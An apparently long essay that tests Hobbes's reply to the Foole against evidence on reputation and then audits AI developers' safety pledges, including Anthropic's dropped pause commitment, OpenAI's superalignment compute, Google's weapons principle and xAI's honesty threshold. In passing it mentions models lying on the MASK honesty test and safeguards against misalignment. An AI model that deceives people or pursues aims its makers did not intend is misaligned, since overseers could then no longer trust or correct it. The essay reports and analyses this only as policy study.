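Hobbes thought that people who keep their word out of pride are too rare to rely on. People who keep their word without fear of punishment seem fairly common, at least when doing so costs them $4. This counts against the Foole's view as a description of human beings, but it doesn't support Hobbes's reply to him, since nobody in the experiment could lose a partner by cheating, and the Bs who promised to roll and then took the $14 profited from it.

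### The Maghribi traders

Medieval merchants had much more at stake. A trader in Cairo who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could lie about the price and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif studied how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean, dealt with this problem in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo.

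In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and later work, Greif argued that the Maghribi traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news of one another's conduct in business letters, and collectively refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. In Greif's best-known example, Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused in 1055 of embezzling another merchant's money. When the news spread, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent.

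Greif also explained why a merchant who had lost nothing would join the boycott. An agent stays honest because he wants to keep his job and to get other jobs later. A known cheat whom nobody else will hire has fewer future jobs to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Hiring someone with a clean record is therefore cheaper, even for a merchant who doesn't care about the man who was cheated. This improves considerably on Hobbes, who only asserts that keeping a covenant-breaker is a mistake. But the merchant has this incentive only as long as he expects the others to refuse too. If they would hire the cheat, the cheat has as much to lose as any other agent and costs no more to keep honest.

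Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this history in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that the Maghribis used courts to enforce contracts and went into business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition in operation. If they are right, the Maghribis kept their agreements at least partly because of what Hobbes called a common power, and the case cannot show that exclusion works without one.

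Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, with a count of the surviving documents. He concluded that the law played only a marginal part in controlling overseas agents, and that Edwards and Ogilvie had relied on unrepresentative or irrelevant cases.

Counting the boycotts and lawsuits in the merchants' letters cannot entirely settle which of them deterred cheating, because an effective threat of either would leave few cases to count. The groups of students who cooperated best expelled the fewest members, because the threat was enough. The merchants may well have relied on reputation to choose whom to hire and on the courts for disputes that reputation could not settle. That would make the Maghribis weaker evidence for Hobbes than Greif's account suggests, although still some evidence that merchants avoided people who had cheated their colleagues.

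### Cheating partners and harming outsiders

Companies operate under courts, but researchers can try to separate what a company loses through legal penalties from what it loses because people trust it less. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The reputational penalty, which is the expected loss of future income from lower sales and costlier contracts and financing, was more than 7.5 times as large.

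According to the University of Washington's announcement of the study, for every dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Expected legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss, and damage to the firm's reputation accounted for $2.71.

Researchers estimate this kind of reputational loss indirectly. They start with the fall in a company's share price, subtract the parts they can explain by legal penalties and the correction of false figures, and attribute the rest to reputation. The remainder may also reflect other bad news, such as evidence that the managers were incompetent as well as dishonest. But the estimate would have to be far too high for legal penalties to be the larger part of the loss.

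Environmental offences look different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that share prices fell when companies broke environmental laws, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. Companies that faced larger penalties lost more. According to a summary of the same name by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The first press report of an allegation cut a company's share value by 1.69% on average. When cases that first came to light at settlement were excluded, about a fifth of the loss might have been reputational, but that fifth was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

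This evidence predates social media and the growth of investment funds that advertise their concern for the environment. The researchers also took their cases from a single newspaper and had figures for fines in only 148 of them. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis on the original data and then on more recent violations. They found smaller falls in share prices in the newer cases and still no significant reputational penalty.

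The obvious difference is who gets hurt. A company that falsifies its accounts deceives the investors it will soon ask for more money, while one that poisons a river mostly harms people who neither buy from it nor lend to it.

Fraud and pollution also differ in other ways. False accounts are usually deliberate, while a spill may be an accident, so a partner who cares about a company's disposition will worry more about false accounts. Fraud also suggests that the company's other figures, which investors rely on, may be wrong. We can't determine which of these differences matters most by comparing fraud with pollution.

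Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, offer a better comparison because they look at different kinds of victim within one system of regulation. British financial regulators announced each case publicly only once, with full information about the penalty, so the researchers could measure the market's reaction to all the news together. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when a firm had harmed its customers or investors, but they found no such losses when it had harmed third parties. In an earlier version, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported that a fine for harming third parties had "if anything, a weakly positive effect" on the share price.

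The positive effect is hard to interpret and may not be real. Investors may have feared a larger fine. They may also have learned that the firm was willing to make money for them at other people's expense.

A simple mechanism may explain the difference. A customer who learns that a bank has cheated other customers thinks he may be next, so he leaves or asks for better terms. If the bank has cheated only outsiders, he learns little about how it will treat him, and he may even have benefited through lower prices. Similarly, an investor in a polluting factory gains from what it saves on filters until the factory is fined, and then he loses money. The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, since misconduct against customers may differ from misconduct against strangers in other ways.

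People who respond in this way are protecting themselves rather than punishing a wrong, so the size of the wrong need not matter to them. This is close to Hobbes's view, since his confederates throw out the covenant-breaker because he is dangerous to them. But he leaves out the possibility that a man may be dangerous to everybody except his confederates. In Hobbes's terms, partners respond much more to injury than to damage.

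In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market will not penalize those wrongs itself. They cite the very large fines that banks later paid for misconduct in the foreign exchange markets and over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, as a sign that regulators had begun to recognize this.

An AI company's partners can also be among the people it endangers, since customers might suffer directly if a model behaved badly in their systems. But a customer faces much the same risk from a catastrophe whether or not he keeps buying, so leaving protects him far less than leaving a dishonest bank would.

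### Targets that disappeared

Most safety pledges are voluntary, so a company's promise to cut its carbon emissions is a closer parallel than fraud or pollution, which are usually illegal. Such a promise is public and often has a deadline. It mainly benefits people who do no business with the company, and the company can usually rewrite it.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined whether 1,041 firms kept their promises to meet emissions targets for 2020. They took the targets from CDP, which collects companies' reports on their emissions, and included only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the relevant emissions. According to the firms' own reports, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320, or 31%, stopped reporting on the target without saying whether they had met it.

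Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention its climate target for that year. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Jiang and colleagues think some firms quietly dropped targets they were likely to miss and others replaced theirs with more ambitious ones, so a disappearing target is not always a broken promise. As a group, the firms whose targets vanished cut their emissions about as much as those that reported success. But among the vanished targets whose outcome the researchers could calculate from disclosed emissions, 63% would have been missed. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of these firms dropped their targets in 2020.

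The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Twelve firms issued press releases about the results of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the failed firms, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure. The three failures that the press covered were all among these 26, so none of the 52 firms that kept quiet received press coverage.

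The firms that failed also seem to have gone unpunished. The researchers found no significant change in share prices or trading over the three days around the news. Media sentiment, environmental ratings and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders did not get significantly worse either. They checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier reports of slow progress, or had made allowances for the pandemic or for ambitious targets, but none of this explained the result. The one exception was MSCI, a ratings company, which gave lower environmental scores to firms that had missed unambitious targets. This makes sense, because missing an easy target reflects worse on a firm.

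Firms benefited from making the promises, as media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after they announced their targets. A firm could therefore collect a small reward for promising and keep it after failing, which is what the Foole had in mind. Firms that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some of these never meant to keep their word, having seen how little happened to firms that failed.

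Targets disappeared more often in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure. The researchers suggest that firms under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. A developer that amends its safety framework to avoid violating it under SB 53 would be making the same choice. Alternatively, the researchers note, firms in less regulated countries may report success more generously.

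The study relies on self-reported data from firms, and the firms that set targets were larger and greener than the others that report to CDP. It included only 88 failures, so it could have missed a modest penalty.

We also can't easily tell from this whether investors would punish a failure they knew about. Two of the failures, at FedEx and the food company Kraft Heinz, made headlines. From the day before the article on each company to ten days after it, FedEx's shares fell by 4.2% relative to their expected performance, and Kraft Heinz's by 5.8%. Shareholders put forward environmental proposals at both companies the following year. Perhaps investors would have punished the other failures too if they had been publicized. But these are only two cases, and other events could have moved the share prices in that time.

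A later paper by the same researchers makes this explanation less likely. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 2,417 announcements of new targets and found that share prices tended to fall in response. They fell more when the promise was more credible, and the firms with the worst reactions later cut their emissions more. Investors seem to have recognised the serious promises and disliked them, presumably because keeping them would cost money. The earlier study found no significant reaction to announcements, but it covered only 90 firms.

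If investors value a company less because of a promise they expect it to keep, they might value it more when it abandons the promise. Neither paper shows that they do. Such a reward would be the opposite of the penalty Hobbes's reply depends on, and investors' weakly positive reaction to British fines for harming third parties is consistent with it.

### When people exclude a promise-breaker

The table sets the evidence side by side. "Others" are the people who might stop dealing with the offender.

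| Case | Who suffered | Did others learn of it? | What the offender lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding in the expulsion games | The group | Always | Often his place in the group |
| Maghribi agents who cheated | A merchant in the group | Often, by letter | Future work, if Greif is right |
| US accounting fraud | Investors | Yes | Over 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| UK misconduct against customers or investors | Trading partners | Yes | Nearly nine times the fine |
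| UK misconduct against third parties | Outsiders | Yes | No detectable reputation |
| US environmental violations | Mostly outsiders | Yes | About as much as the legal penalties |
| Missed emissions targets | Mostly outsiders | Rarely | Nothing detectable |

All these kinds of study fit the idea that information has to reach the people who could leave. The students saw every contribution on a screen, the merchants wrote to one another, and a regulator announced the frauds. News of most of the missed climate targets never reached the people who could have left. Information alone is not enough, however, since investors knew about the environmental violations and the British offences against third parties.

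The corporate studies agree most closely that partners exclude a promise-breaker only when what happened to the victim could also happen to them. The experiments cannot confirm this, because a free-rider in a public-goods game harms the same people who vote on whether to exclude him. A good test would let a group decide whether to expel a member who had made the group richer by cheating another group.

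Small groups make it easier to exclude promise-breakers, but they may not be necessary. The students and, on Greif's account, the Maghribis had to act together, which is easier when people know who belongs and what the others will do. Investors in a fraudulent company can each sell or demand a higher return for their own reasons, without any agreement, and the company suffers as much as if they had organised a boycott. But if partners have no selfish reason to leave, a large market gives them no other reason to do so.

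There is least evidence on whether offenders have to be replaceable for others to exclude them. Greif's merchants could hire a different agent, and the Brown students could manage with fifteen members. But the students at Bonn expelled people they could not replace, even though they lost tokens by doing so. They lost only a few, so their choice is weak evidence that a business would give up its only supplier of something important.

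When a developer openly drops a safety pledge, people know about it, but most of those who deal with the developer are not the ones it let down. On this evidence, it should expect to keep its investors and most of its customers, unless they take the change as a sign that it will break its promises to them too. It has more to fear from employees and donors who gave it something because of the pledge, since it let them down.

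## The record of kept, changed and broken safety pledges

To judge whether a developer's partners had reason to leave, we first need to know whether it breached a pledge, amended it or let it lapse. A developer breaches a pledge when it acts against it while it is still in force, and amends a pledge when it changes the text before acting. A pledge lapses when it expires or disappears before the developer has performed it. Developers have mostly used amendments to end their pause commitments, the pledges that would burden them most. The breaches that outsiders can prove are generally smaller, such as publishing a safety document late or not at all.

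### Two audits

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most systematic check on the 2023 White House commitments, though it now describes a past generation of models. It scored all sixteen companies that signed: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

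The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% there, and eleven scored zero. Only Google and Inflection got the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power.

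These scores don't measure how often companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero on security. Other scores were too generous. Companies that made no audio or images passed the watermarking indicators automatically, which helped give watermarking the highest average of any commitment. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

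All sixteen companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which they would surely have wanted to advertise anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, some of the highest scores went to companies for promising what they already did, and the Foole would gain nothing by breaking such a promise.

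The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and depends more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from evidence the institute had gathered by June 3, 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators, from bug bounties to military contracts, and each expert decided how to weigh them. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

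The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had backtracked too.

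The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and adapt their models. These concerns about neutrality matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing a company's old and new frameworks.

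The same panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the best mark of any company, though the index also recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. A customer who left Anthropic because it dropped its pause commitment would have had to buy from a company whose framework the panel rated lower, or do without.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, calls itself "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It also promises that "we will pause training" if a model in training turns out to be as capable as one that needs the next level of security and Anthropic does not yet have that security. In the worst case, Anthropic would withdraw a model already on sale or delete its weights.

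The escape clause, in footnote 17, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a less careful rival. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on February 24, 2026, it did not use the exception in the footnote. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the danger that careful developers will pause while careless ones carry on, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". It thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. As far as the document goes, Anthropic amended the rule before the exception applied, so it never had to do what the footnote required in return.

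Besides dropping the word "pause", Anthropic weakened or dropped other commitments. Williams and Freund explain that it once required itself to have security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, but now only recommends this to the whole industry. It has also dropped the requirement for a written case that the risks were acceptable once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals had weaker ones. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

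It made three new promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model capable of transforming research, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
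- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

The promise to match careful competitors resembles Hobbes's second law of nature, under which a man lays down his rights if others do the same. But Hobbes thought nobody was fit to judge his own case, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead and whether its competitors' arguments are strong.

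Anthropic also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report. The company must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements keep some of the conditions in the old footnote.

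### The defence

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarized the company's reasoning to TIME, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. An Anthropic executive complained that it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Holden Karnofsky helped to invent this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he makes the longer case for it with three main arguments, speaking for himself and not the company.

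First, the later requirements were impossible to meet in time. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross thresholds within two years that called for protection against states. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection so quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause. Staff had worked urgently towards the previous level because they could reach it, but the next level left them choosing between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvements.

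Second, the policy would have penalized Anthropic for honestly declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, because the company would then have had to slow down or stop. This put what Karnofsky calls "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to find that its models had not crossed them. He felt that pressure, but doesn't think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

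Third, a pause would not have persuaded anyone. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its models were safe from misuse by people trying to make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the danger was high. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

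The second argument seems to me the most important, but it applies to every conditional promise, since anyone who makes one has a reason to deny that the condition has been met. An insurer, for example, has a reason to deny that your house burned down. People usually deal with this by letting someone else judge whether the condition has been met, rather than dropping the promise. Version 3.0 does this only to a small extent. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that could transform research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable. Its chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version leaves out too much.

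The third argument does better under Hobbes's rule that only a new fear can void a covenant. The fear of competitors was not new, and Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. But Anthropic had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, and it admits in its official announcement that the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". This is at least a new fact, although a company that finds danger harder to measure than it expected might also conclude that it should be more careful.

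Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic did not wait until it needed the escape clause. He thinks that using the clause would have alarmed nobody, and would have taught other developers that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thinks a last-minute change would have looked worse than one made in advance on principle. I agree that it would have looked worse, but if Anthropic had waited, it might never have needed the clause.

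### The complaint about broken promises

Anthropic's most persistent critics mostly don't think it should have kept the commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. He also thought people who break promises should answer for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Habryka in an April 2026 post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and takes a similar view. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not do what it had said.

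Their complaint depends on what Anthropic's employees told people. When a critic objected that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had obviously not read the policy. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

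According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger replied that he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, and the policy did say that the company could revise it. But when someone says they have bound themselves, people don't usually take them to mean that they can release themselves whenever they like. Rewriting the policy also didn't change what employees had said in conversation, and someone who took a job or gave support because of those assurances can reasonably call the change a breach.

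According to Mowshowitz, this had happened before. Many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, they heard that it had never promised not to. A smaller dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards by the time its models reached the level before it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from May 2025, accused the company of dropping this promise when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy in force that month does leave the details of the next level to "a future update".

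A pattern like this matters if Boonin-Vail is right that Hobbes's confederates exclude people for their dispositions. We can infer little about a company's disposition from one change of mind after two and a half years, but more from several changes that all suited the business, even if each had a good explanation.

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be and was trying to work out which firm commitments would do the most good. Habryka answered that a company can't find this out by trying out firm commitments, because a commitment made on trial isn't firm.

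Williams and Freund cautiously support Anthropic's decision. They think it had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. But version 3.0 still allows that argument if the board approves it, which weakens their point. They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model, and that other companies will drop their own commitments without adopting the risk reports. They would have liked Anthropic to add some unconditional promises that are easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff working on the new safety goals.

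In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change in an exchange with Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode. Calvin had published nine complaints about the company, including the new policy and the separate, thinner framework it wrote to comply with California's law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei said that Anthropic needed the flexibility. He accepted that it could have handled three of the other matters better, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. He then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year to its own disadvantage, such as supporting California's law, filtering out dangerous biology, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

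Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. The list is good evidence that the company will give up money for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep a promise it has come to think unwise, because it had never promised to do most of these things.

### OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team broke up in May 2024, after both its leaders left. That month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never come close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was integrating the work into the rest of its research.

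The four years do not end until July 2027, and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 is a tiny part of what it has now, so the company may be able to say that it has used that much for safety somewhere. On that view the pledge has merely lapsed, because the team that was supposed to get the computing power no longer exists. To a researcher who joined the team because of the promise, it looks more like a breach. It is closer than almost anything else in the record to the case in Hobbes's reply, because the researcher had already done his part.

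In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that it was not meaningfully adding to the overall danger. The clause is a retreat, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers say, but OpenAI stated the exception before it needed it. Partners should look for this when judging whether a developer is following a rule or deciding case by case. Anthropic had also stated an exception in advance, in its footnote, but it later changed the rule anyway.

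There is a dispute over whether OpenAI broke a safety pledge when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, explains that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but it concedes on page 29 that what it did may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

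In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it admits it has no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both found no ambiguity in the framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and by that standard OpenAI would probably lose. But no independent body settles such questions before a model goes on sale, so OpenAI in effect interpreted its own promise.

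### Google and Meta

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It deleted the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the deletion by saying that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

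Deleting the promise was an amendment. Whether it also wronged anyone depends on whether Google's employees had ended their protest in return for the promise. If so, they had already carried out their side of a bargain, and Google owed them more than an explanation. Google could answer that it had published the principles voluntarily and that nobody had agreed to anything.

Google has also been slow to publish safety information. In the White House commitments, it promised reports on all significant new public releases. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. This is a poor excuse because the public could already use the model, but the breach was minor and Google soon corrected it.

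The case of Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering, is more serious if Gallagher is right. Google's framework requires new tests whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing tests applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, Google may have done the tests it promised, but for a week it pointed the public to tests of a different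 model.

There is less evidence against Meta. According to the index, it is one of the four companies that went back on their pause commitments, but it also rose from sixth place to fourth overall, partly because its new framework describes the risks in more detail. Meta may have made its framework more thorough while weakening its promises.

### Late and missing frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft by the deadline, and it was mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months late.

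Under an unusually clear rule in the August version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, the company released a coding model one week later that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it writes and runs code by itself. xAI later released another model that scored 49%. This may be a coincidence, but a company that wanted to satisfy its rule while changing as little as possible would aim for about that number.

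Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, also signed at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. This is the clearest breach of all, because publishing nothing breaks the promise under any interpretation. Yet it has attracted far less anger than Anthropic's amendment, perhaps because people never expected much from Mistral or Z.ai. The attention a broken promise gets seems to depend on how seriously people took it, which puts companies that made their promises sound serious at a disadvantage.

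### Pledges kept at a cost

Anthropic kept a burdensome safety promise in May 2025. Its policy required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build these filters into every product without making it slow or expensive. Other staff dealt with customers who wanted exemptions or whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. They also persuaded the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. Karnofsky is confident that Anthropic would not have got this far without something like the policy, but is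 unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

This is probably the best evidence that a safety pledge has changed what a developer did. The facts were uncertain enough that a company reasoning like the Foole could have declared the model safe, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. However, the policy also required better security against theft, and the version that took effect on May 14 left out theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the weights. Karnofsky says that staff disagreed about whether the standard had ever covered such people. He thinks that covering them was unrealistic in the time available, and that the standard without them was not very ambitious.

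Karnofsky thinks the pledge worked mainly because everyone in the company knew about it. Anyone who obstructed it met resistance, and failure would have embarrassed the company and annoyed its leaders. Hobbes relied on a much harsher penalty. If Karnofsky is right, embarrassment was enough while the goal was achievable, but nobody expected embarrassment to keep Anthropic to a pause that might last for years.

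Anthropic later made another sacrifice when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions and lost the contract. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also kept promises, such as publishing safety frameworks and paying outsiders to find flaws, but they gave up much less to keep them.

### How outsiders find out

Hobbes's reply assumes that other people learn of a breach. The table shows how they learned of these cases.

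| Pledge | What happened | Type | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 | Amendment | Anthropic announced it |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Google deleted it in February 2025 | Amendment | The published principles changed |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment | The team broke up in May 2024 | Lapse, arguably breach | Insiders talked to a reporter |
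| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment | GPT-5.3-Codex came out with measures that may fall short | Disputed breach | OpenAI's own safety report |
| Google: new tests for much stronger models | Google cited an older model's tests for Deep Think | Disputed breach | A watchdog asked, and a later release suggested the answer |
| Google: reports on major releases | The Gemini 2.5 Pro card came about three weeks late | Minor breach, put right | The card was missing |
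| xAI: framework by February 2025 | The full version came six months late | Breach, put right | The deadline passed |
| xAI: no release above 50% on a lying test | xAI released a model that scored 71.9% | Disputed breach | The model's score |
| Mistral and Z.ai: framework by February 2025 | Neither had published one by June 2026 | Breach | The frameworks were missing |

Only the superalignment case depended on insiders. In nearly all the others, outsiders could work from what the developer had published or failed to publish. Secret breaches may not be rare, since people looking for breaches can mostly see only what developers publish. If OpenAI had written a vaguer safety report, or xAI a vaguer rule, there would have been less to argue about. Like the firms that admitted missing their climate targets, companies that are open about their safety work therefore run a greater risk of exposure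 than companies that say nothing.

Policy changes take some effort to follow even when a developer makes them openly. The changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists four revisions after version 3.0, on April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8, so anyone relying on the policy would have had to reread it about once a month.

Employees are best placed to notice a secret breach. Anthropic promises to show most of its staff its unredacted risk reports, to let them report violations anonymously and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. It will also pay an outside firm to check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's procedures, though not whether its models are safe. But the Future of Life Institute found that, of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers thought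 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated some whistleblowers worse than their policies implied.

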